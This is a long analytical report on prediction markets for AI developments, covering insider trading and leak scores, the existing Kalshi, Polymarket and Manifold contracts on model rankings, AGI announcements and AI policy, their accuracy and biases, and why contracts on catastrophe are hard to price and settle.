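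Mitts and Ofir searched more broadly and found much more suspicious trading, flagging 210,718 combinations of a wallet and a market with total profits of about $143 million. About 70% of the flagged positions made money, but this is weak evidence of inside information because profit was one of the criteria for flagging them. Macey and Enriques make a more useful comparison between how often these traders won and the prices they paid. Those prices implied that the traders would pick the winning side 74.35% of the time, and they did so 75.03% of the time. Only the most suspicious positions won clearly more often than their prices implied. Mitts and Ofir accept that their method identifies unusual trading but does not prove insider trading.

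### Measuring leaks in one market

Another approach is to measure how far a price moved before the news came out. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an Information Leakage Score:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 just before the news and ends at $1, the score is 40/80, or 0.5, because half of the total price movement happened before the public knew. This doesn't prove that insiders traded, because skilled outsiders could also have predicted the event.

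The score has proved very hard to use. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to apply it to 12,708 Polymarket markets on military action, company announcements and regulatory decisions. Only 88 produced a score, and only 12 of those scores stayed roughly the same after small changes to the assumed time of the news. Among 32 markets with publicly documented suspicions of insider trading, only one, on the approval of bitcoin funds, produced a score. That score was 0.012, which means about 1% of the movement came before the news.

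One of the main obstacles was vague wording, which often makes it unclear exactly when a "strike" began or when someone was in "custody". Most markets on whether something will happen by a deadline also tend to lose value as time passes. If such a contract opens at 40 cents and drifts down to 10 before the event suddenly happens, the score is −30/60, or −0.5, even if nobody traded on false information. Nechepurenko's typical scores were negative, and correcting for this drift brought the scores for some groups of markets close to zero but left others strongly negative.

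The study therefore provides very little evidence about how common leaks are. The score might work better for AI releases, which become public at a clear moment, but it would need to be tested on those contracts.

### What a working ban would cost

A ban that kept out every insider would probably do little harm to prices across Polymarket. Possible insiders account for a tiny share of trading. Skilled accounts trade in an average of 78 markets each, which suggests that most of them aren't relying on one employer's secrets. *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that suspected insiders moved prices faster than other traders, but only in isolated events.

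That average covers mostly sports, politics and cryptocurrency, and AI releases could be among the isolated events. Betfair's odds stayed about as accurate after it began charging its most successful bettors extra, but horse racing has many other well-informed bettors. By contrast, a staff ban on an AI release contract excludes nearly everyone who knows the date.

Even so, the known cases suggest that insiders' information often reaches the price late or hardly at all. As in Kyle's model, an insider has a reason to trade quietly. One Polymarket account made a profit of about $485,000 on Maduro's removal from power by spending $38,533 on contracts at an average of 7.4 cents each. Its buying had no noticeable effect on the price, according to Macey and Enriques, so people using the market as a forecast got little warning. Another suspicious account placed its first trade on the American and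 Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance.

How much a ban would worsen the forecast depends heavily on when insiders would have traded. Suppose a contract pays out if an AI company releases a model within 30 days, and outsiders rightly put the chance at 30% on the public evidence. Their expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If an insider traded from the first day and moved the price halfway to the truth, as in Kyle's model, the score would fall to about 0.05, so a ban would make the forecast much worse. If the insider traded only in the last 40 hours, as the wallets did before OpenAI's browser launch, the average score over the month would improve by about 0.01, so a ban would make almost no difference.

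If insider trading were legal, employees could trade earlier because they would no longer fear dismissal or prosecution. The known cases may therefore understate how much information legal insider trading would add to AI prices. They are better evidence of how much a stricter ban would remove from today's prices, since the insiders who trade now are those willing to break the rules.

A partly effective ban may be worse than either a fully effective ban or none. Honest employees would stay out, so the market would lose most of their information, while a few dishonest ones would keep trading. Market makers would still need to charge everyone more to protect themselves against those few.

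### Whistleblowing and disclosure instead

Regulators can learn more about a safety problem from a whistleblower than from a market price. If a contract on a serious AI incident jumps from 5 to 40 cents, readers learn that someone is worried, but not which system is dangerous or what to do about it. A whistleblower can tell a regulator which test failed and hand over the evidence. The whistleblower also has a reason to speak clearly, while an insider who trades earns more by keeping the information secret until they finish buying.

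Trading has some advantages over whistleblowing. A whistleblower may face retaliation and usually needs solid evidence before anyone will act, whereas a trader can bet on a hunch. Ten engineers who each suspect that a model has a problem but can't prove it might move a price by trading. If they may not trade, their suspicions are lost unless the company or a regulator has another way to collect them.

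Companies could also remove the insiders' advantage by publishing more. If an AI company announced its release dates a month ahead, employees would have little left to trade on, and the public would have the information too. But Hanson notes that share prices reflect most of the information that affects them before companies officially disclose it. Official announcements therefore tend to come late, and a company has the least reason to hurry when the news is a failed safety test.

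Hanson's paper suggests a way to collect employees' opinions without letting them take money from the public. A company could run a private market for its staff and publish what the prices imply for its shares. An AI company could do the same for a question such as whether it will report a serious incident this year. Companies that run internal markets pay the stakes themselves, so employees don't risk their own money or win money from outsiders.

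Markets run by companies for their employees have had mixed results. Hanson reports that some companies chose uninteresting questions or attracted too few participants, and that some managers disliked how widely the prices spread important information. An AI company would also choose the questions and could close the market if the prices became embarrassing. Employees who thought an incident likely would have to bet against their employer's assurances, so they would need to trust that managers couldn't see who placed each bet.

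## What do existing markets on AI cover, and how well do they forecast?

Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on AI, but AI is a very small part of their business. Sport makes up about 90% of trading on Kalshi, according to Asterisk. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives 81% for Kalshi and 37% for Polymarket. Kalshi's monthly contracts on the top AI model drew about $11.8 million in total between August 2025 and October 2026, based on figures from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). If sport made up 90% of Kalshi's $23.8 billion of trading in 2025, its customers traded $11.8 million on sport about every five hours.

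Polymarket's contracts on the same subject drew about $202 million over those 15 months, but the monthly total fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. Volume also overstates the money at stake, because DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its $1 face value. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 2 cents spends $20 and adds $1,000 to the total. Through early March 2026, Asterisk counted only $25 million of trading on which companies would have the top models, while DeFi Rate's figures for Polymarket alone had passed $110 million by the end of February. Both figures are small beside the $3.8 billion that Asterisk counted in markets on wars, bank failures and similar risks.

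### What people can trade

Most real-money contracts on AI capabilities are about which company is ahead or what a company will announce. Kalshi has a contract on when OpenAI will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. The price therefore forecasts an announcement, which OpenAI might have commercial reasons to make early or delay.

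In December 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11–15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. Traders on Manifold thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before, which works out to about 7% a year for all companies together if the chance is the same each year. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket may have expected OpenAI to announce AGI before most people would agree that it had arrived, or their prices may have been too high. The prices didn't fall as the year went on. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed Polymarket's contract at 16% in late April. In June, Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* showed Kalshi's prices at 28.8% for an announcement before 2028 and 46% for one before 2030.

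Manifold's users write their own questions, and some of these concern what AI can do in absolute terms. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes a question on the length of the tasks a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long they take a skilled person. In June, traders gave a 96% chance that METR's figure would pass 20 hours during the year, and a 98.9% chance of a score of at least 80% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Prices this close to 100% don't help anyone forecast the next threshold.

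Contracts on AI incidents are the rarest. The two that have drawn attention are Kalshi's on a research pause and Polymarket's on an Anthropic training pause, and both are about companies' decisions rather than harm.

The meaning of a policy contract's price depends heavily on the contract's wording. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation also counts laws that restrict Americans' use of foreign AI products or the sale of American ones abroad, according to Solflare. Polymarket's data centre contract pays out for a ban or suspension on new AI data centres anywhere in the United States, according to the rules in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, so a state law should be enough. That probably explains why it traded at 96.9% in April, while Polymarket's page for its AI safety bill contract showed only a 30% chance of a federal AI safety law in May. Someone who read the 96.9%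 as the chance of a national moratorium would have been badly misled.

| Type | Contract | Price and volume in 2026 | Ends | What settles it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Polymarket: company with the best AI model in November | Google 97% on 24 November; $1.95 million including Kalshi's version | 30 November 2026 | Arena's text leaderboard | DeFi Rate |
| Capability | Kalshi: company with the best coding model | Anthropic about 60¢ in August | 31 December 2026 | LiveBench's coding average | 商傳媒 |
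| Capability | Kalshi: OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030 | 46% in June; $809,530 for all dates | 31 December 2029 | OpenAI's announcement | Solflare |
| Capability | Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 16% in April | 31 December 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Struct |
| Capability | Manifold: METR's figure passes 20 hours | 96% in June; 248 traders on the whole list | 31 December 2026 | METR's results | Manifold |
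| Incident | Kalshi: a major AI company pauses research for safety | $27,258 by February | End of 2026 | The New York Times | Longterm Wiki |
| Policy | Kalshi: a law regulating AI | 32% in March | 1 January 2027 | Enactment | Solflare |
| Policy | Polymarket: a US AI safety law | 30% and $98,190 in May | 31 December 2026 | Enactment | Polymarket |
| Policy | Polymarket: a data centre moratorium | 96.9% in April; $38,162 by June | 31 December 2026 | Enactment | Struct |
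| Business | Polymarket: Anthropic worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when it goes public | 66% in November; $319,365 for all ranges | 31 December 2027 | Market value | Polymarket |

Stake caps are unlikely to affect these prices much. DeFi Rate mentions no caps on the best-model contracts. Combined trading in the incident and policy contracts with a known volume is less than two-thirds of $250,000, the stake limit Kalshi proposed in 2023 for people insuring themselves against an election result.

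AI contracts aren't thinly traded by the standards of these venues. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that half of Kalshi's contracts up to the end of 2025 had 47 trades or fewer, and half of Polymarket's political contracts had 443 or fewer. The data centre contract had 1,213. But most contracts on both venues trade too little to forecast well. The closest comparison is Kalshi's House contracts, which were inaccurate. Crane and Strumpf blame this on the weak incentives that come with low volume.

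### How the best-model contracts work

Polymarket runs a monthly market on which company will have the best AI model, and Kalshi runs one on which model will be on top. Both use Arena's text leaderboard. For the December contracts, Kalshi will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December and Polymarket at noon, so a model that takes the lead at 11 a.m. could win on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. They also break ties differently. Polymarket compares the models' unrounded scores and then, if necessary, picks the company that comes first alphabetically. Kalshi uses the score, then the number of votes, then the earlier release date.

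Both December contracts use rankings with "style control", Arena's statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, turned off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)* shows that in December 2025 Polymarket had a contract on the same leaderboard with style control on. Because the setting can change which company ranks first, two contracts on the best AI model could pay out on different companies on the same day.

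Whether a contract names a company or a model matters even more. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with a score of 1,539, followed by two other Google models, Argon (1,528) and Neon (1,523). If Neon overtook Carbon, Polymarket's Google contract would still pay, but a Kalshi trader who had bought Carbon would lose.

Kalshi's contracts can also all lose, as they did in July, September and October 2026, when the winning model was one that Kalshi had not listed. Anthropic won on Polymarket in July and September, so adding up Kalshi's prices for Claude models would have understated Anthropic's chances. An unlisted company could also win Kalshi's coding contract. In August, Abacus.AI had no contract, though it was fifth on LiveBench, about 3.5 points behind the leader. 商傳媒 reports that the expert panel that doubted Anthropic's lead gave a 9.5% chance to a winner that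 Kalshi had not listed. When all the listed contracts can lose, their prices should add up to less than $1, and the difference is the chance that they all lose.

A high price doesn't mean that the leader is much better than its rivals. Arena's users compare models' answers, and the scores work like chess ratings, so a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of those comparisons equal to

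1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Carbon's 16-point lead over Neon implies that users prefer Carbon's answers about 52% of the time, so a company could be almost certain to finish first even if most users hardly notice the difference.

Relying on a single published source to settle a market is also risky. Alexander describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which was settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid the "yes" side, the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute fired a staff member after saying the change was unapproved. Arena's ranking depends on many users' votes, which may be harder to change than a map, but traders could try to vote repeatedly for the company they had bet on.

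### What a risk forecaster can learn from them

The best-model prices can give early warning of a release, because the lead usually changes when a company releases a new model. They also move after launches. According to 吳, Meta's chance in the October contract rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. The prices show how close traders think the race is, which may help in judging how much pressure companies face to release models quickly.

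Prices in markets on which AI model ranks first reveal almost nothing about how capable that model is. A ranking is relative, so prices needn't change if every company's models improve by the same amount. The "thinking" version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 won Kalshi's contract every month from March to June 2026, but this doesn't mean that AI stopped improving during those months.

Arena also doesn't test the abilities that worry risk forecasters most, such as hacking or helping to make a pathogen. Its users vote for the answers they prefer, so a model could become much more dangerous without ranking higher. Models that companies keep for internal use don't appear in the ranking.

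Safety measures and government decisions can also move the scores. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls. It brought the model back on 1 July with new safety filters, which also catch some harmless coding requests. According to 商傳媒, some experts think the model's LiveBench score of 85.99 already includes the effect of the filters. If so, a contract on that benchmark forecasts how well a company's filtered product performs, whereas a forecaster worried about stolen or misused models wants to know what the model can do without the filters.

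An article in Asterisk is harsher about the whole group, arguing that the contracts are too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. It says Kalshi's weekly contracts are too short to inform a decision and that AI experts don't consider Arena's votes a credible measure. Its author runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which compete with prediction markets, but these objections don't depend on that.

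### The missing questions

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have an actively traded contract on a fatal AI accident, a system escaping its developers' control, or a model passing a test of dangerous abilities. Alexander lists questions that he thinks important disagreements depend on, including whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers didn't intend). He notes that such questions are often long-term, conditional on something else, or hard to settle. He thinks these problems have solutions, but that the venues have little reason to pursue them while sports betting is so profitable.

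The law explains some of the gaps. American exchanges that list a contract on an AI-enabled attack face a CFTC review, which they would almost certainly lose. But Polymarket's main exchange has been offshore, and Alexander says this is why it could concentrate on wars and other geopolitical questions while Kalshi mostly offered sport. AI incident contracts haven't flourished on Polymarket as war contracts have, so lack of interest seems to matter more than American law, though Polymarket may also have avoided them for fear of bad publicity.

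Kalshi's COVID contracts were legal but thinly traded. Asterisk concludes that health markets like these can monitor a risk but not detect one, because a story attracts enough traders only once it is big. A contract on AI accidents would probably have few traders until an accident was in the news, which is too late for a warning.

The questions on dangerous abilities have no obvious legal problem. A contract on whether a model will pass a published hacking test would settle on a score, like Kalshi's LiveBench contract. It must therefore be missing because there is little interest in it or because exchanges haven't thought of it.

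Markets on loss of control are harder to settle, because no leaderboard or official body decides when it has happened. Polymarket had a similar problem after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, when the United States announced that it would run Venezuela. Its contract defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, and it settled as "no", which angered traders who had bought "yes". Deciding whether an AI system was out of control could be even harder, since the company that built it would hold most of the evidence. Such a contract might also take years to settle, which would put traders off.

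### How accurate are the prices?

Nobody appears to have published accuracy scores for AI contracts alone. The nearest evidence is in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which studies Polymarket and treats technology as a separate category. It measures returns on contracts that cost less than 10 cents (longshots) and on those that cost 90 cents or more (favourites). If prices were accurate, buyers of both would roughly break even before fees. In technology, buyers of longshots lost money on average and buyers of favourites gained, so unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied.

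Buyers of technology longshots lost money in the study. The loss is clear when every contract counts equally, but it could be due to chance when purchases are weighted by the money spent. The evidence that longshots are overpriced is strongest in politics and cryptocurrency, while in sport buyers of longshots gained. The technology category also includes contracts that have little to do with AI's abilities, such as those on company valuations. Still, a contract on an AI disaster would usually be a longshot, and this evidence suggests that a price of 5 cents may overstate the risk.

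*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* has no technology category. It puts Polymarket contracts on technology launches in "Other", together with celebrity events and internet memes. But its political category includes government policy, so it should apply to contracts on AI laws. The study fits a number b to each category. If prices don't lean towards "yes" or "no" in general, the true odds are the price's odds raised to the power b. A b of 1 means prices are accurate, and a higher b means they are too close to 50 cents.

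For Kalshi's political contracts more than a month from settlement, the exponent b is 1.73. The AI regulation contract traded at 32 cents in March, which implies odds of 0.32 to 0.68, or 0.47. Raising those odds to the power 1.73 gives 0.27, a probability of about 21%. The correction is rough, because election contracts may not behave like contracts on bills, and the study estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise. But a reader who treats the price as a 32% probability is probably overestimating the chance of a law.

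Other categories show different errors. Sports prices are close to accurate in the last two days, when b is between 0.90 and 1.10, but b reaches 1.74 more than a month ahead. Weather is the category closest to science, and its prices are too extreme in the last two days, when b is between 0.69 and 0.97. An event priced at 75 cents happened about 69% of the time in weather and 89% of the time in politics. We can't tell which of these patterns, if any, the capability contracts follow.

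*How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Scientific American, June 2026) reports mixed opinions among researchers about prediction markets. The chance of 2026 being the hottest year on record was 34% on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated 28%. He considered some of the climate bets reasonably close to expert estimates. Climate is a favourable case, though, because anyone can download the temperature data.

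The other examples were less reassuring. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May, Polymarket's price for a pandemic declaration that year reached 19%, then fell to 5%. One infectious-disease researcher called the chance of a global outbreak very low, and the epidemiologist Bill Hanage said the bets reveal something about how the public feels. Polymarket also gave a 16% chance that a quantum computer would break Bitcoin's encryption by the end of 2027, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought was probably too high. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets, warned that a price may reflect short-term mood or the wording of a contract, and is less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. These examples compare market prices with expert opinion, which can also be wrong.

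A few settled AI contracts have documented prices. The Deep View, an AI newsletter, quoted two in December 2025. The others come from 吳, the Polymarket listing *OpenAI predictions & odds*, and Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, which tracks Polymarket prices. The data on winners comes from DeFi Rate.

| Date of price | Best model at the end of | Favourite and price | Winner | Squared error |
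|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| 25 April 2026 | April 2026 | Anthropic, 88% | Anthropic | 0.01 |
| 13 May 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic, 72% | Anthropic | 0.08 |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 |

The five contracts have an average Brier score of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The three prices recorded within seven weeks of settlement average 0.06, and the two recorded three to six months ahead average 0.49. Five contracts are far too few to judge how well these markets forecast, especially as one event, Google's loss of the lead in February, caused both large errors. The sample also includes only prices that someone happened to record.

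Accurate late forecasts are not very impressive when the lead seldom changes. In Polymarket's 15 monthly results, the previous month's winner won again in 12 of 14 cases. Picking that company would have been right in the April and June contracts. It would have been wrong in October, when traders favoured Google although Anthropic had won in September. By the middle of that month, however, traders may only have been following the current leaderboard. In December 2025, traders favoured the previous month's winner, Google, which lost. Early forecasts are the ones that matter for planning, and in this small sample they were poor.

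At least one early price was right. In April, Orrery showed a price of 84 cents for the release of GPT-6 by the end of the year, on just $35 of trading in a day, and OpenAI has since released the model.

We can compare traders' forecasts with experts' when Kalshi's coding contract settles on 31 December 2026. In August, traders gave Anthropic a 60% chance of finishing first, while an expert panel gave it 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight panellists thought that OpenAI could change the race by releasing a version of GPT-5.6 under its coding brand, Codex. If Anthropic finishes first, the squared error will be 0.16 for the traders and 0.42 for the panel. If it doesn't, the errors will be 0.36 and 0.12. On the assumptions used earlier for capped and uncapped election markets, it would take about 64 independent questions with a gap this large between the forecasts to show which group forecasts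 better.

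## Would AI prices be informative if the restrictions were lifted?

AI prices may be uninformative mainly for reasons other than limits or law. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that most prediction markets stay small because few people want to trade in them.

Whitaker and Mazlish divide traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", meaning skilled professionals. Savers prefer shares, which tend to grow in value, to contracts on which one person's gain is another's loss. Gamblers like bets that settle quickly on events they already follow. In late March 2024, people had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament. Sharps trade to win money from savers and gamblers, so they stay away when those groups do. Whitaker and Mazlish point out that Britain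 allows betting on almost anything, yet Betfair offered only a few dozen markets outside sport. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have run internal prediction markets, which don't need public customers, but Asterisk reports that all of these trials were small.

Trading on Kalshi soared after it added elections and sport, contrary to Whitaker and Mazlish's prediction that the market would stay roughly the same size even without legal obstacles. But sport makes up most of that trading, which fits their account of what gamblers want. Contracts on AI benchmarks and AI laws have been legal throughout, and apart from the monthly bets on the leading model, they have attracted little money. Legal obstacles and weak demand overlap as explanations, because a venue that a regulator might close has trouble winning customers.

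### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys a contract and holds it cannot use the money until the contract settles. Suppose a safe investment pays 4% a year, and an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening within five years. A "no" contract that pays $1 after five years if there is no disaster will then pay 99 cents on average. About 81 cents in the safe investment would grow to the same amount (0.99 / 1.04⁵), so traders have no reason to pay more than that for "no". Since "yes" and "no" together cost $1, the price of "yes" can stay near 19 cents, about 19 times the true chance, and nobody gains by correcting it.

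The same trader would pay at most 0.01 / 1.04⁵, or 0.8 cents, for "yes". At any price between 0.8 and 19 cents, a well-informed trader does better by staying out. For an event with probability q, a safe annual return of r and T years to settlement, this range runs from q / (1 + r)ᵀ to 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ. Its width is 1 − 1 / (1 + r)ᵀ, which does not depend on q.

| Years to settlement | Width of the range at 4% | Highest lasting price of "yes" if the true chance is 1% |
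|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 2 | 7.5 cents | 8.5 cents |
| 5 | 17.8 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 10 | 32.4 cents | 33.1 cents |

The width is the total interest the two sides give up. One "yes" and one "no" together cost $1, which the venue holds for five years and then pays out. The lost interest is worth 17.8 cents today.

The calculation gives the largest error that can last. For the price to be that far too high, people who overrate the danger or enjoy long shots must first push it up.

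Most AI contracts end too soon for the cost of tying up money to affect their prices much. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 traded at 16 cents in late April, with eight months to run, and that cost could explain only about 2 of the 16 cents. The effect could be much larger for Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030, which stood at 46 cents in June. If its traders earned no interest, the price could stay at 46 cents even if the true chance were 38%.

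### Interest on open positions

Kalshi, however, began paying traders 4.05% annual interest on cash and open positions in October 2024. According to its help page, the rate is now 3.50% for accounts that average at least $250 over the month. A trader who could get 4% elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point a year. In the five-year example, this lowers the highest price that "yes" could hold from 19 cents to about 3 cents. For the AGI contract at 46 cents, the true chance would be at least about 45%.

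Polymarket pays 4% interest on positions, but only in markets it selects. One list of these included markets on elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but no AI markets. Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on contracts from another exchange, ForecastEx.

Paying interest drew much more money into two-year contracts in Maresca's simulated markets. Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2. Every trader started with $10,000 and privately saw the number of successes in 200 random draws, which succeeded at the event's true chance of either 5% or 95%. The traders bought and sold for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe and a risky investment. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination of settlement time (four days or two years) and interest (paid or not).

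Without interest, final prices missed the true probability by an average of 2.0 percentage points in the four-day markets and 2.8 in the two-year markets. Interest cut the two-year error to 2.1 points, removing about 83% of the difference between the two kinds of market. It reduced trading costs less, narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices in the two-year markets from 2.7 cents to 2.3, compared with 1.3 cents in the four-day markets.

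The error from waiting was far smaller than theory or real markets had suggested. A model that Maresca adapted from earlier work predicted an error of about 6 points over two years. Page and Clemen (2013) found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points on Intrade when contracts had more than 100 days to run. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, partly because traders in real long-term markets also have less information.

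The design of the simulation may also explain the small error. With 200 draws each, nearly all the traders would have estimated the chance to within about three points, so they were unlikely to push the price of a 5% event towards the 12 cents that waiting costs would allow. Real AI markets include people who think disaster is likely and people who think the idea is absurd. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they rarely bought contracts in pilot runs. The experiment is good evidence that paying interest brings informed money into long-running markets, but it can't show how long a crowd's mistake would last in one.

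### What a 3% price means

Cheap contracts are often overpriced even shortly before they settle. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. People who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. At such low prices, small errors in probability cause large percentage losses. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time pays back 3 cents on average, a loss of 40%.

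The researchers fitted a straight line to the difference between outcomes and prices. With both measured in percent, it is

actual frequency − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

At a price of 3 cents, the line gives a frequency of about 1.4%, so a reader who sees an AI disaster at 3% on Kalshi should probably treat the chance as closer to 1.5%. The line is no use for the cheapest contracts, because it gives a negative frequency at 1 cent.

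Lifting stake caps would not remove this bias, which appeared on Kalshi even though its contracts had no tight caps. Heavy trading didn't remove it either. The bias was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but the busiest fifth was no less biased than the middle one. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professionals don't trade against the bias because the markets are small and the bets are risky. Someone who sells "yes" at 3 cents risks 97 cents to gain about 1.6 cents on average, and half the contracts attracted less than $9,000 each.

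They reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree and slightly exaggerate small chances. In their version, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. They call this bias modest, and it is for a 40% event, where the average belief would be 40.9%. But for a 1% event, the average belief would be 5.4%. The model was fitted to ten broad price bands, so applying it to a 1% event is a stretch, but the result suggests that ordinary exaggeration matters most for the rare events that risk forecasters care about.

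The bias is less consistent on Polymarket. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* found that buyers of technology contracts below 10 cents lost about 21% when every contract was weighted equally, which would make a 3% price mean a probability of roughly 2.4%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also checked whether the bias comes from the cost of tying up cash. In some Polymarket events, one dollar can back a whole set of competing outcomes, so betting against a long shot takes less money. If tied-up cash caused the bias, buyers of cheap contracts should lose less in those events, but they lost 7.8% there and 5.9% in the others. The events differ in other ways, but the result is evidence against tied-up cash as the main cause.

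These corrections are rough for AI contracts with a year or more to run. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that the bias can change as information arrives and less time remains. The Kalshi estimates cover only the final ten days.

### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

Admitting insiders and removing every cap would not make the price of a contract on human extinction informative, because the winners of a bet on extinction would be dead. "Yes" is worth nothing to someone who trades for money, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. "No" pays in every future in which the buyer is alive to spend the money, so it is as good as any safe investment. Two traders with very different estimates of the danger would therefore agree on what each contract is worth.

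Hanson's post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, used estimates of which even the most pessimistic gave only a one-in-a-million chance, over two centuries, of a shock that destroys 95% of capital. But speculators would not price in extinction, since it destroys all assets and investors. Calm financial markets are therefore no evidence that extinction is unlikely. An extinction contract can still have a price. On Manifold, *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* showed Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, on fewer than 500 units of play money. Nobody could collect on this contract, so its prices are closer to poll results.

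Economic collapse is a partial version of the same problem. Let v be the value of a dollar to the trader after the event, compared with its value otherwise. The price at which a trader who thinks the chance is q would neither buy nor sell, ignoring interest, is

p = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

If the chance of collapse is 10% and a collapse would leave a dollar worth a tenth as much, a contract that pays $1 on collapse is priced at 1.1 cents. If a dollar would be worth nothing afterwards, as with extinction, the price is zero however likely the event is. The price can also be higher than the probability. A trader who would lose their job in a disaster, while the currency held its value, might value a dollar three times as much afterwards and pay 25 cents for a contract on a disaster with a 10% chance.

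Markets on smaller events don't have this problem, because after an AI accident that kills 100 people or a cyberattack on one company, the exchange is still open and a dollar buys what it did before. Their prices can reflect the event's probability where the law allows the contract, but they don't measure how often such events lead to catastrophe. If a serious accident has a 10% chance, someone who thinks one in ten such accidents would end in catastrophe gets a 1% risk of catastrophe from this source, while someone who thinks one in a thousand would gets 0.01%.

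One of several proposed ways around the payment problem is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could end the world, in return for $200 plus inflation if the world is still here in 2030. If both could earn 1% above inflation elsewhere, the bet breaks even at a 43% chance that the world ends by then, or 27% if they could earn 3%. A commenter on Econlib (2017) noted that the bet also depends on both parties, or their estates, remembering to settle. An exchange could not easily copy this arrangement, because it would require the pessimist to deposit the $200 at the start, leaving nothing extra to spend.

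Hanson's *Refuge Markets* proposes selling tickets to a shelter and to a matching holiday resort, perhaps valid only if a stated crisis occurs. Both tickets gain value as the crisis becomes more likely, but only the shelter ticket gains value when people expect a disaster to follow. Comparing the prices therefore isolates the risk of disaster. This works only for disasters that people in the shelter could survive. Buyers might also doubt that the operator would honour the tickets. Hanson replies in *Compare Refuge, Resort* that a substantial chance of the tickets being honoured is enough, unless that chance varies with the policy that the prices are meant to judge.

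Interest rates are another possible signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people who expect AI to kill them, or to make them much richer, have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise. Because either expectation would raise rates, a rise would not show whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

### Who decides what happened

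Even if a contract can pay its winners, someone must decide who won. Polymarket sends disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake it on a vote. Those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winning voters, so voters try to guess how the others will vote. The truth is usually the obvious guess, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, but a vague term in the contract can leave no obvious answer.

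Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that might have counted, news outlets changed how they described his clothes, and the voters switched sides several times before settling on "no". In another case, the voters paid out on a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine that had not been agreed. Polymarket's staff objected two minutes before the deadline, then reversed their position when the vote didn't change. Alexander considers the mineral deal the only outright failure of the voting system and the rest honest disputes about ambiguous rules. Kalshi has also had disputes, including one over a contract on the Oscars' television audience, which it settled using a preliminary figure from The New York Times. The newspaper reported a higher figure the next day.

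AGI is a much vaguer term than "suit". Suppose there is a 20% chance that most experts will agree by the deadline that AGI exists, and that the exchange would rule "yes" in half of those cases and in a tenth of the others. A contract that pays $1 on "yes" is then worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 cents. If the chance of expert agreement doubled to 40%, the price would rise only to 26 cents. Kalshi avoids the vagueness by asking instead whether OpenAI will announce AGI.

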